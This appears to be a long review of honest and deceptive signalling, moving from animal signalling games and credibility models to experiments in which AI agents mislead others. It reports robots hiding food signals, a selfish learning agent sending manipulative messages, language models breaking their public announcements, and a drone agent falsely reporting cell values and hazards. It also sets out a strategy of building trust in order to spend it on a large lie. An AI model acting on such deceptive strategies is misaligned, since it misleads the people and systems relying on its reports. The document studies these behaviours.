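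Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.3, d is 0.2 and r is 0.5. A healthy chick would then gain 0.2 by begging successfully, and a needy one would gain 0.7. Begging is honest if its cost is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, so the minimum cost equals what a healthy chick would gain by lying.

This result supports Zahavi less than it seems to, because begging harms needy chicks only under the game's assumption that it does the same harm to every chick. Kane and Zollman also point out that Maynard Smith's game always has another equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), in which chicks never beg. In some cases both parent and chick do better in that equilibrium than with honest but harmful begging.

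### The cost of lying

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, dropped the assumption that a signal has a single cost. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and incurs no cost. Real penalties are less drastic, but Lachmann and colleagues show that honest signals can still have almost no cost if the cost rises steeply enough just above the animal's true quality.

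Lachmann and colleagues use male sparrows to show how cheap signals could stay honest in nature. A sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights and takes little energy to grow. Other sparrows attack males whose bibs exaggerate their ability, so the cost falls on cheats. This works because a rival can test the claim by starting a fight. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before choosing him, so they argue that she has to rely on a signal that is costly even when it is honest. They predict cheap signals where interests coincide or where listeners can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

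By this test, honest alarm calls should not need to be costly, since a listener can often find out soon afterwards whether there was a predator. But a listener that detects a false alarm may still be unable to punish the caller. A babbler can hardly chase down a drongo, and a Siberian jay's neighbour goes home to its own territory. Lachmann and colleagues also leave open why any individual would take the trouble to punish a liar when others share the benefit.

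A general solution came from Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They consider a signaller that asks for an amount z of some resource, while the receiver wants to give it only ẑ, an amount that depends on the signaller's quality. If B is the benefit of receiving z, they ask what else must be added to B so that the signaller does best by asking for exactly ẑ. Close to ẑ, the answer is

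T = D − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the extra benefit of asking for slightly more. The third makes the payoff peak at the honest request, so asking for more or less leaves the signaller worse off. D is the cost or gain to an honest signaller, and it can be zero. D doesn't depend on z, so it cannot affect how much the signaller asks for. The terms are less independent when benefits and costs are multiplied together, as survival and mating success are, but honest signals can still have no cost or bring a gain.

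This refutes the claim that honesty requires a costly signal, but it does not show that honest signals in nature are usually free. Számadó and colleagues note that honest signals will still be costly if the weakest signallers send nothing and incur no cost, and stronger signals always cost more. Those assumptions are reasonable for some signals. The solution also describes only honest equilibria, and a population may never reach one.

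### A test with students

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender learned whether their quality was high or low and sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same if they gave it to a high-quality sender or refused a low-quality one.

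The researchers varied the extra cost of sending the more expensive symbol. One set of games had no extra cost. In another, the extra cost was 1,500 forints for everyone, which was more than the prize. In the third, it was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones, so only a liar would lose by using the symbol. The researchers separately varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for that symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints.

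| Extra cost of the expensive symbol | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| The same for all senders | 56% | 52% |
| Higher for low-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

Guessing would give 50% in each column. The amount honest senders paid made no reliable difference. Signals were honest 60% of the time when honest senders paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when they received money. That part of the test was rather weak, because the amounts differed by only 200 forints, a sixth of the prize. Still, under Zahavi's principle, signals should stop being honest when honest senders are paid to send them, and they did not.

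The receivers' 58% shows that players may not reach an honest equilibrium even when the game has one. By the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality senders were avoiding the expensive symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders were using it. Receivers also gave the resource to more than a third of the senders who used the cheap symbol.

### Partly honest signals

If lying has a cost, but not one high enough to prevent it, signals can be honest some of the time. In the chick example, suppose begging costs 0.05 instead of 0.2 and only one chick in ten is needy. If parents fed every chick that begged, all the healthy ones would beg too. Parents would then do better to ignore begging, and healthy chicks would have no reason to beg. Once the healthy chicks stopped, parents could trust begging again.

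These incentives balance in what Kane and Zollman call a hybrid equilibrium. Needy chicks always beg, healthy ones beg 44% of the time, and parents feed one begging chick in four. A healthy chick that begs therefore gains 0.2 a quarter of the time, which exactly offsets the 0.05 it loses by begging. Only a fifth of begging chicks are needy, and at that proportion parents do equally well whether they feed a begging chick or refuse.

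Kane and Zollman compared how easily the two kinds of signalling evolve by simulating 1,000 random versions of the game, each with a low-cost and a high-cost signal, and starting populations from many random points. In the great majority of versions, populations were more likely to settle on partly honest use of the low-cost signal (a hybrid equilibrium) than on fully honest use of the high-cost one. The simulations left out mutation and chance, and compared only these two explanations of honest signalling. They also do not show that hybrid equilibria exist in nature, where observers could easily mistake them for honest signalling with some errors.

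### A warning game

The same reasoning works for warnings. Danger is present in a share π of periods, and only the caller knows when. The caller always warns of real danger. In a share o of the safe periods, it could also profit from a false call, perhaps because another animal has found food worth stealing. In the other safe periods, it has nothing to gain and stays silent. A false call gains the caller g if the listener responds and costs it k either way. From here on, k is this cost, including any punishment and lost credibility, rather than the cost of checking a warning.

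Listeners respond if reliability, q, is above the belief threshold, c/L, so, as before, they can tolerate false calls in up to a share f* of safe periods. There are three possible outcomes.

**Lying never benefits the caller (k ≥ g).** Even if listeners always respond, the caller loses at least as much from a false call as it gains, so it stays honest and listeners heed every warning.

**The caller gains by lying but has few chances to (k < g and o ≤ f\*).** The caller lies at every chance. Listeners know this but respond anyway, because true warnings are common enough to make responding worthwhile.

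**A believed lie gains more than it costs, and chances to lie are common (k < g and o > f\*).** If the caller lied at every chance, listeners would stop responding, and each lie would lose the caller k. If it never lied, listeners would always respond, and lying would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the caller lies just often enough to hold reliability at the threshold, and listeners respond with probability k/g. A false call then gains g × k/g = k on average, which equals its cost, so the caller does no better by lying than by staying silent.

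Suppose g is 4 and k is 1. In the third case, listeners respond to one warning in four. They cannot tell true warnings from false ones, so they also ignore three in four of the true ones.

The table uses the earlier example, with 10 dangers in 1,000 periods, L equal to 20 times c, and f* at about 19%. The caller's profit is in the same units as g and includes only its gains from false calls.

| | k = 5, g = 4 | k = 1, g = 4, chances in 10% of safe periods | k = 1, g = 4, chances in 50% of safe periods |
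|---|---|---|---|
| False calls | 0 | 99 | 190 |
| True share of warnings | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| Warnings heeded | All | All | One in four |
| Listener's total loss | 10c | 109c | 200c |
| Caller's profit | 0 | 297 | 0 |

The last column shows the earlier break-even point, where the warnings are worth nothing to the listener on average. The caller gains nothing from its lies either, even though it has five times as many chances to lie as the caller in the middle column, because listeners know how often it is tempted. If it could commit to lying just under 190 times, listeners would respond every time and it would gain nearly 570. But it can't make that promise credibly, since it would always gain from one more lie.

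In the third case, doubling the punishment k from 1 to 2 doubles the share of warnings that listeners heed, from a quarter to a half, but the caller still lies 190 times. The number of lies depends on how many the listener can tolerate, which k does not affect. Someone who only counted false alarms before and after would conclude that the punishment had failed. The lying continues until k reaches g, when it stops completely.

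### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The game assumes that an unsuccessful lie carries the same penalty as a successful one. If only victims punish, a caller that nobody believes may go unpunished. Lying is then worthwhile whenever there is any chance of a response, so in the third case the caller would lie at every chance and listeners would do best to ignore all its warnings, including the true ones. Listeners heed a quarter of the warnings only because failed lies are punished too.

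The listener also cannot see when the caller has a chance to profit from lying. If it could, as capuchins perhaps can near contested food, it could judge warnings given at those times separately. Suppose there is something to steal in half of all safe periods, and danger is equally likely whether or not there is. Listeners would then heed every warning when there was nothing to steal and one in four when there was. They would ignore 37.5% of true warnings instead of 75%, with no change in the punishment for lying.

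A third assumption is that the caller always warns of real danger. It may not, if it sometimes makes mistakes and listeners punish them as harshly as lies. Suppose a caller gains 1 by giving a true warning, perhaps because it saves a relative, and loses 4 by giving a mistaken one. It should then call only when it is at least 80% sure of the danger. A listener that would act on a 5% chance of danger would want warnings at much lower levels of certainty. Heavy penalties for false alarms can therefore silence honest callers, and counting false alarms would not reveal the missing warnings.

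Both sides also need to know roughly how often the caller is tempted to lie and what it would gain. Animals would have to reach the balance by learning or evolution, and may keep overshooting it. In Kane and Zollman's description of the chick game, populations near the hybrid equilibrium circle around it. Lying spreads while trust is high, then trust falls, lying becomes rarer and trust recovers. Data from a single season in such a population could show almost any mixture of honesty and trust.

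It is debatable whether the false calls in the third case count as deception. Listeners know that only 5% of warnings are true, and Eilat and Neeman (2023) argue that a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) similarly separates lying, which depends on what a message means, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it. Under the biological definition, false calls are deceptive if listeners' usual response benefits the caller, and here the benefit only just covers the cost of calling.

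### Credibility as part of the cost

Much of k may be the loss of future trust. Suppose a caller gains v in each period in which listeners trust it, because they act on its true warnings in ways that help it. Let δ be the chance that the relationship lasts for another period, and m the chance that listeners discover a lie and stop trusting the caller for good. A lie then costs it, on average,

m × v × δ/(1 − δ)

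in addition to any direct punishment. If v is 0.5 and δ is 90%, certain discovery costs the caller 4.5, enough to deter it from a lie worth 4. If listeners discover only half of its lies, the cost falls to 2.25, and lying pays. It also pays if the relationship has only an 80% chance of continuing, because even certain discovery then costs just 2. If ten callers sound alike and share the blame equally, a liar bears only a tenth of the lost trust.

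The threat to stop listening is also weak when the stakes are high. Under the earlier counting rule, a listener with a 5% threshold loses trust so slowly that a single lie does the caller very little harm.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, reach a related conclusion for an adviser who is the listener's only source of information. The listener could threaten to ignore the adviser forever after one lie, but carrying out the threat would hurt both of them, so they would have good reason to resume cooperating. If they can renegotiate in this way, the listener can still get honest advice, but only by sometimes acting as the adviser would like, so it loses part of the benefit of that advice. The model also requires the truth to come out after each decision, and a listener that flees without looking may never find out whether the warning was true.

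### Building trust in order to spend it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considered a listener who is unsure of the other party's motives and can judge them only by its actions. A dishonest party then has a reason to be reliable for a while, and at some point a reason "to cash in on his reputation".

Suppose a caller gains nothing from true warnings, and listeners will never trust it again after one lie. Most of its chances to lie are worth 4, but each period brings a 2% chance of one worth 50. The relationship has a 90% chance of lasting through each period. The caller therefore has about a 15% chance of ever getting a future chance worth 50, which makes keeping its listeners' trust worth about 7.6. Since that is more than 4 but less than 50, the caller should pass up every lie worth 4 and lie when it can gain 50.

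A caller that waits for a large prize before lying has the same record as an honest caller until that prize appears. In about 85% of cases, the relationship ends first, so most of these callers finish with clean records. A clean record over small stakes therefore gives a listener little protection when a false warning would gain the caller much more than usual. A listener could defend itself by limiting how much a caller can gain from any one warning, or by checking the most consequential warnings whatever the caller's record.

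Some liars can rebuild their reputations. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender who faces a new receiver in each period. Each receiver sees every past message and whether it was true. The sender always wants the receiver to act, and lying costs it some share of what it gains when the receiver does. Suppose acting is right for the receiver 10% of the time, and the sender's true lying cost is a quarter of its gain. If receivers know this cost, the sender can average at most 0.10 of that gain per period, which is what it would get by always telling the truth. If receivers think the cost might be as high as 90% of the gain, the limit rises to 0.17.

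The sender profits because receivers think it may be more scrupulous than it is. This works only if the most scrupulous kind of sender also lies now and then, so that a single lie does not reveal that a sender is less scrupulous. The less scrupulous senders can then lie, lose some of their reputation and rebuild it. But Pei also finds that liars can do worse if receivers suspect that the sender may be one for whom lying is never worthwhile. Moderately honest senders then have more to gain by copying that strictest kind. They lie less, so a lie becomes stronger evidence that the sender is one of the least scrupulous.

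Concern for reputation can also stop an agent from sharing true information. Kivinen and Kuzmics cite work by Morris in which an adviser doesn't want to seem biased and therefore cannot fully reveal what it knows. A caller known for raising false alarms might likewise keep quiet about a faint but real sign of danger. False warnings can also come from callers that are honest but bad at spotting danger. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies these theories to people delegating work to AI, therefore treats honesty and ability as separate traits. A listener that confuses them may punish an honest caller for lying when it was only mistaken, or excuse a deliberate lie as a mistake.

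### When talk is free

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still be partly honest if the two sides' interests overlap. The sender reports a range that contains the true value rather than the value itself.

Suppose danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The listener wants to match its response to the danger, while the caller always wants a response 10 points stronger. The caller cannot credibly report exact levels, because it would add 10 to each and the listener would subtract 10. But it can honestly use two words, "low" for anything up to 30 and "high" for anything above. The listener responds to "low" with 15, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 65. At a danger of 25, the caller would like a response of 35, which is closer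 to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". At exactly 30, it would like 40, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the words.

If the caller wanted a response only 5 points stronger, three words would work. At 25 points or more, no set of words would, and the listener should ignore the caller. Coarse messages keep the caller honest because they leave no way to exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would produce a stronger response than even the caller wants.

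Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that a chick's honest begging to its parent can be free in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions, and that free signals leave both better off than the alternatives others had studied. Kane and Zollman explain that this works in a version of the game with more than two levels of need, where chicks with different needs send the same signal.

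The warning game has its own form of cheap talk, although it does not allow messages of different strengths. If k is zero and the caller stays silent whenever it has nothing to gain, the outcome depends only on how often the caller can profit from a false warning. In the numerical example, if it can do so in more than 19% of safe periods, listeners should ignore every warning. If it can do so less often, they should heed every warning, even though the caller lies at every chance and nobody punishes it.

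## Artificial agents in experiments: learning to mislead and to stop listening

The signalling games show when a false message should benefit its sender, but not how a sender comes to use one. Experiments with artificial agents can show how, and because researchers set the rewards and record every message, they can count false messages more exactly than they could in the wild. Most messages in these experiments concern where food is, what an agent is about to do or how much something is worth, and few are warnings.

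### Robots that hid their food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated robots in groups of ten. Each group searched a square arena 3 metres across that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also flash a blue light that the others could see. Each robot had 33 genes that controlled how it moved and flashed. The best-scoring fifth of 1,000 robots produced each new generation. The researchers ran the simulation for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

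When researchers made the robots flash at random, blue light became a guide to food because successful robots gathered around the food. Other robots evolved to approach the light. But only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. When the researchers let flashing evolve as well, the light was most informative in generation 16, and then robots began to keep their lights off near food. From generation 53 on, they flashed less beside the food than beside the poison.

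A sender that turns off its light withholds information rather than raising a false alarm, so the listeners' behavior is more useful here. On a scale from −1 (always moves away from blue light) to 1 (always approaches), the robots' response averaged about 0.2 when flashing was random but only 0.06 once senders could hide, a drop of roughly two thirds. This change came from selection over many generations, and no robot learned during its own life.

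Flashing near food and attraction to the light both persisted. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time, and listeners still approached the light slightly more often than they avoided it. Mitri and colleagues explain that as listeners responded less, a robot that flashed near food attracted fewer rivals and lost less by it, so selection against flashing weakened. The partly honest outcome in the warning game also depends on each side's response to the other, but incentives maintain it, whereas among the robots random mutation kept reintroducing flashing that selection was too weak to remove. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, flashing near food fell by a third.

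### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used agents that learn by trial and error from rewards to cover a grid together or reach separate goals. The agents sent each other lists of numbers, which a neural network computed from what each agent could see. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a whole team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and continued training that agent while the others stayed fixed. It learned to send manipulative messages and did significantly better than the cooperative team.

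This agent's training ignored the other agents' rewards and did not reward it for misleading them. Manipulation emerged where agents competed for a limited resource. The teammates' networks stayed fixed while the agent learned, so they could not learn to discount its signals.

The selfish agent also had an advantage over a drongo, which finds out only whether its last call worked. The training procedure calculated how a small change in a message would alter each teammate's choices, then adjusted the messages to raise the selfish agent's own reward. An agent exchanging text with another company's model would not normally have this information about its listener. The experiment shows that indifference to others can be enough to produce misleading messages, but it probably exaggerates how easily an agent would learn to send them.

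### Language models that break their announcements

Language models can say one thing and do another without any special training. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since overtaken. Five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, heard the others' announcements and then chose its action. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

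| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar: go out or stay at home; the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: catch up to 5 fish each; nobody gets any if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: somebody must give up a small reward, or everyone suffers a larger loss | 29% | 62% | 66% |
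| Public Goods: put up to 5 tokens in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link: choose an effort level; rewards depend on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already written over 90% of the breaks into their private plans. GPT was the main exception, planning only 4.5% of its breaks in the volunteer game. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what drives a model's choice. They also ask the agent separately what it will do and what it will say, which may suggest to it that the two can differ.

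Agents did not always benefit from breaking their announcements. In the dinner game, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost exactly what each agent earns when all five order the cheap dish. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. They broke about as many announcements and earned 2.00. By the biologists' definition, the Llama agents' announcements were false but not deceptive, because the Llama agents gained nothing from how the others responded.

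### What changed over ten rounds

After each round, agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and scored each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Some then became much more honest. In the public goods game, GPT broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the tenth, while Claude went from 100% to 8%. In the dinner game, Claude's rate fell from 100% to 6% in a single round, then later rose to between 12% and 28%. GPT broke at least 90% of its announcements throughout the dinner game, and Llama did the same in the dinner and bar games.

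In the volunteer game, GPT's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% to 33%. Shi and colleagues call this the only case of increasing deception. But Llama's rate in the same game started at 98%, fell to 41% in the second round, and then rose to 70% by the tenth.

Greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation. In the public goods game, each token in the pool adds half a token to the group's total, so average earnings show how much agents gave. By the tenth round, Claude agents were giving about 2.1 of their 5 tokens, while GPT agents were giving less than 0.1 and had become honest about keeping the rest. An agent gains little by promising to contribute once nobody believes such promises.

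Claude agents in this game quickly discounted each other's announcements. After the first round, in which every agent did something other than what it had announced, they gave each other a trust score of 1.00, the lowest possible. In the second round, 83% of announcements were true, but the average score rose only to 1.98. It passed the midpoint of 3 after the fourth round and reached 4.19 after the tenth.

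If a score of 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, these agents rated each other's reliability at 25% after two rounds, 56% after four and 80% after ten. The actual shares of announcements kept were 42%, 62% and 80%. The scores therefore roughly follow the earlier counting rule with no starting record, though the agents were slightly more cautious at first. After one bad round, they doubted true announcements for several more rounds.

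### Mixed groups at the dinner table

Shi and colleagues also tested mixed groups, usually with one agent from one model and four from another. A lone Llama did badly in the dinner game. They suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If so, when the other agents promise to order cheap dishes, Llama orders one itself and then helps pay for the expensive dishes they order instead.

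Their payoffs provide a check on this. All five diners split the bill equally, so one who orders the expensive dish always earns exactly 5 more than one who orders the cheap dish. Average earnings therefore show how often each side ordered the cheap dish. The table covers groups in which the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent earned | Others earned (each) | Others' false announcements | Lone agent ordered cheap | Others ordered cheap |
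|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 79% | 31% | 0% |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | 14% | 52% | 0% |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 88% | 66% | 97% |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 85% | 11% | 92% |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Llama ordered cheap more often among the agents that made fewer false promises, which is evidence against the idea that it lost out by believing such promises. The Claude agents always ordered expensive, and since only 14% of their announcements were false, they must usually have announced this. Llama still ordered cheap about half the time with them and earned almost nothing. The GPT agents falsely promised to order cheap far more often, yet Llama ordered cheap in only 31% of rounds with them.

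The scores Llama gave the GPT agents also count against the idea that it was too trusting. They averaged 1.2 out of 5 in the first five rounds and 1.8 in the last five. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did in groups made up only of Llama agents. An agent that always orders the expensive dish can profit from Llama without deceiving it.

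This doesn't rule out the original explanation. When Llama announced last among the GPT agents, it ordered the cheap dish 58% of the time and earned only 0.23. Hearing the others' promises first may have influenced its announcement and then its order, although every agent heard all the announcements before choosing a dish. To separate the two explanations, researchers could script the other diners to always order the expensive dish and vary only what they announce.

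On either explanation, Llama did not learn to protect itself. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

The results for two-agent minorities are harder to interpret. Two Llamas among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did, the reverse of the result for one Llama. But some of these figures look as though the labels have been swapped. In the fishing game, a lone GPT agent made false announcements 62% of the time, and the Llamas around it did so 18% of the time. With two GPT agents, the reported rates are 16% for the GPT agents and 92% for the Llamas.

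### A false warning of a crowded bar

The bar game comes closest to a false warning, because an agent that announces it is going out is telling the others that the bar may be crowded. An agent gets 10 for an evening at a quiet bar, −5 at a crowded one and 0 at home. Staying home therefore gives up 10 if the bar would have been quiet, and a crowded bar leaves the agent 15 worse off than a quiet one, so the belief threshold is 10/15, or about 67%.

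In groups of five Llama agents, nearly every agent announced that it would go and then stayed home, as average earnings of 0.01 imply. Two of them could have gone and earned 10 each. The agents had already planned privately to stay home, so the others' false announcements probably did not keep them there.

A lone Claude among four Llamas discounted the announcements and went out. It earned 7.40 a round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last, so it must have gone out on at least 74% and 86% of evenings, respectively. The Llamas averaged 0.04. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in this game as below 0.40, but their full results put the gap between Claude and the Llamas at 8.51, the largest in any game. Claude's earnings did not reduce the Llamas', since they would have earned 0 at home anyway.

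A lone GPT agent trusted the Llamas almost as little. Its average trust score for them fell from about 2 in the first five rounds to 1.1 in the last five. Yet it earned only 1.30 or 3.30 a round, which suggests it went out on roughly 13% or 33% of evenings. An agent can stop believing a warning and still act as if it were true, perhaps because it has no better way to predict how many others will turn up.

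False announcements also kept agents from benefiting from the true ones. Five GPT agents, whose announcements were false about half the time, had an average payoff of −0.88 a round, which is worse than staying at home every night. Five Claude agents, whose announcements were false 37% of the time, averaged 0.71. If exactly two agents had gone out each night, the average would have been 4.

These results apply only partly to danger warnings. An agent that announces its own plans can still decide whether to make the announcement true, while a monkey that calls "leopard" cannot. Every agent also learned after each round which announcements had been false, whereas an animal that flees may never find out whether the alarm was. The stakes also differ, so a caller that is right half the time is worth heeding in the predator example, where the threshold is 5%, but not in the bar game, where it is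 67%. Claude's readiness to ignore Llama is therefore no evidence that it would ignore a doubtful report of serious danger. Raising the loss at a crowded bar from 5 to 190 would lower the threshold to 5% and test this directly.

### A scout that reported false hazards

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran an experiment that did include false reports of danger. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth from −1 (a hazard) to 2. In each round, a coordinator gave the first drone four target cells and their true values. The first drone reported these to the second, which could not check the report. The second drone chose a cell, and then the first chose from those that remained. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

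Over eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone made 128 reports, of which 72 were false. The share of false reports ranged from 37.5% in one run to 75% in another. Most often, the drone understated a cell worth 2 as a 1 or inflated a cell worth 1 to a 2, which was enough to change which cell looked best.

In a run that Huang and colleagues describe in full, the second drone took the cell reported to be worth 2 in every round, but that cell was always worth 1. The first drone then took the cell that was really worth 2, apparently including in the last round, and finished with 8 points to the second drone's 4. The team lost nothing, because it could earn at most 3 points from each round's targets. With true reports, the second drone would presumably have taken the best cell each time and finished with 8 points. Telling an agent to put the team first cannot prevent lies like these, because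 they only change how the team's points are divided.

In the last round, the first drone gave a deceptive alarm in the biologists' sense. It reported a cell worth 2 as a hazard, the second drone kept away, and the first apparently took the cell, much as the female monkey took the maize. In the same round, the first drone also reported a real hazard as a cell worth 1.

The second drone never discounted the reports in this run, and it is not obvious how it should have. If it had discounted them by taking the cell with the second-highest reported value, it would have earned between 3 and 5 points instead of 4. It would have done better in two rounds but gone to the hidden hazard in the last. A listener that cannot check reports gains little from knowing that many are false unless it also knows which ones.

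In related experiments, Huang and colleagues found that instructions to behave fairly often did not stop agents from exploiting others when they could still benefit from it. Auditing reports or changing the payoffs might work better, since both would reduce what an agent can gain from a false report.

### Vague talk in Among Us

Outright lies were much rarer in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), in which agents played a text version of the game Among Us. Each of the 1,100 games had four to eight players, all running Meta's Llama 3.2. Crewmates complete tasks while hidden impostors try to kill them without being caught. After someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player.

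Google's Gemini classified the players' remarks. Of those it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were false and 0.7% left out something relevant, with the rest unclassifiable. None of these types reliably predicted who won. Evasive remarks were more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to rising suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players have more chances to make remarks of any kind.

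The low rate of falsehood may not reflect much honesty either, because only 1.7% of impostors' remarks were claims of fact. About 98% were proposals or requests, such as a suggestion to check a particular room, which can mislead people without making a claim that could be false.

Crews that used their discussions to eject more players were more likely to win, but holding more discussions made little difference.

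The game's alarm is the emergency meeting, which any player in the cafeteria can call and which stops all other activity. An impostor could use a meeting to interrupt the crew's tasks or to accuse an innocent player. Milkowski and Weninger did not analyse false emergencies, but comparing how crews voted after meetings called by impostors with how they voted after meetings called by crewmates would test whether these agents discount a suspicious alarm.

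### Why adding honest agents can increase deception

In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) found that trying to reduce deception among agents by adding some that always tell the truth can backfire. Their simulation had 900 simple agents, none of them language models, which tended to copy the strategies of more successful neighbours. Deceivers misled others, truth-tellers were honest and checked nothing, and investigators were honest and checked what others told them.

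In the main version of the model, a deceiver gains 0.1 against a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 against a deceiver, and a truth-teller finishes 0.25 ahead of an investigator because it avoids the effort of checking. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third. The population cycles among the three strategies, with deception rising when few agents check and falling when many do.

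Song and colleagues then fixed some agents permanently as truth-tellers or investigators. The table shows the strongest effect each type had on the agents that could still change, and the share of fixed agents at which it occurred.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 85% deceivers, with 13% fixed | 66% truth-tellers, with 29% fixed |
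| Everyone connected to everyone | 70% deceivers, with 30% fixed | 80% truth-tellers, with 20% fixed |
| A few agents have many connections | 89% deceivers, with 2% fixed | 74% truth-tellers, with 1% fixed |

Song and colleagues explain that fixed truth-tellers give deceivers a permanent supply of easy victims. The payoffs suggest that fixed truth-tellers also help to drive out investigators, the agents that keep deception in check. Each one adds 0.1 to a neighbouring deceiver's score but takes 0.25 from a neighbouring investigator's. Fixed investigators have the opposite effect and make it safe for other agents to be honest without checking what they are told.

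Adding more fixed agents did not always strengthen the effect. In the network where a few agents have many connections, nine investigators among 900 agents produced the strongest response. This sharp peak may depend on whether some of the nine happened to be well connected.

Raising the penalty for exposed deceivers did not end the cycles, but this is weak evidence against punishment because the penalty in the published formula reduces a deceiver's loss instead of increasing it. A deceiver that meets an investigator receives (1 − ε)(γ − θ), where ε is the exposure penalty, γ is the cost of checking and θ is the cost of deceiving. With γ at 0.25 and θ at 0.4, raising ε from 0 to 0.8 shrinks the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

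The model also assumes that investigators are never wrong. Real checks sometimes miss a lie or reject a true report, and rejecting a true warning of danger could do far more harm than the check was meant to prevent.

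## Connected vehicles: false hazard reports and how networks reject them

Some cars can warn each other by short-range radio, and a warning can make the receiving car brake or replan its route. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of message used in Europe. Awareness messages give the sender's position, speed and heading. Perception messages list objects the sender's sensors have detected, such as pedestrians. Hazard messages report dangers such as a crash or a broken-down car.

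According to *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), only a small number of production vehicles send even routine awareness messages. Researchers therefore study false messages mainly in simulation.

In the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, three programs in the receiving car use the messages. One follows the car in front, one responds to emergency braking and one looks for possible collisions at junctions. If their requests conflict, the emergency braking program takes priority, followed by the junction program. The car includes its new speed in its next message, so other cars may react to it.

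### Who gains from a false report

*Securing vehicular ad hoc networks* (Raya and Hubaux, 2007), an early analysis of the field's security problems, describes drivers who send false reports to divert traffic from a road and free it for themselves. In the paper's illustration, two cars spread the false report and a third gets the clear road. Raya and Hubaux call such attackers rational because they want a personal benefit, unlike malicious attackers, who only want to do harm.

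Suppose a detour adds 5 minutes to a trip and a real jam would add 20. The belief threshold is then 25%, so a route planner should ignore reports that are true less often than that. The threshold for slowing down after an emergency-braking warning is probably much lower, because a crash is much worse than a short delay. But hard braking can also cause a crash if another car is close behind, which raises the threshold.

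A selfish driver has more reason to report a false traffic jam than a false emergency stop, since the driver gains very little when the car behind brakes. False braking warnings are more likely to come from faulty equipment or someone who wants to cause harm.

### What false messages did in a simulation

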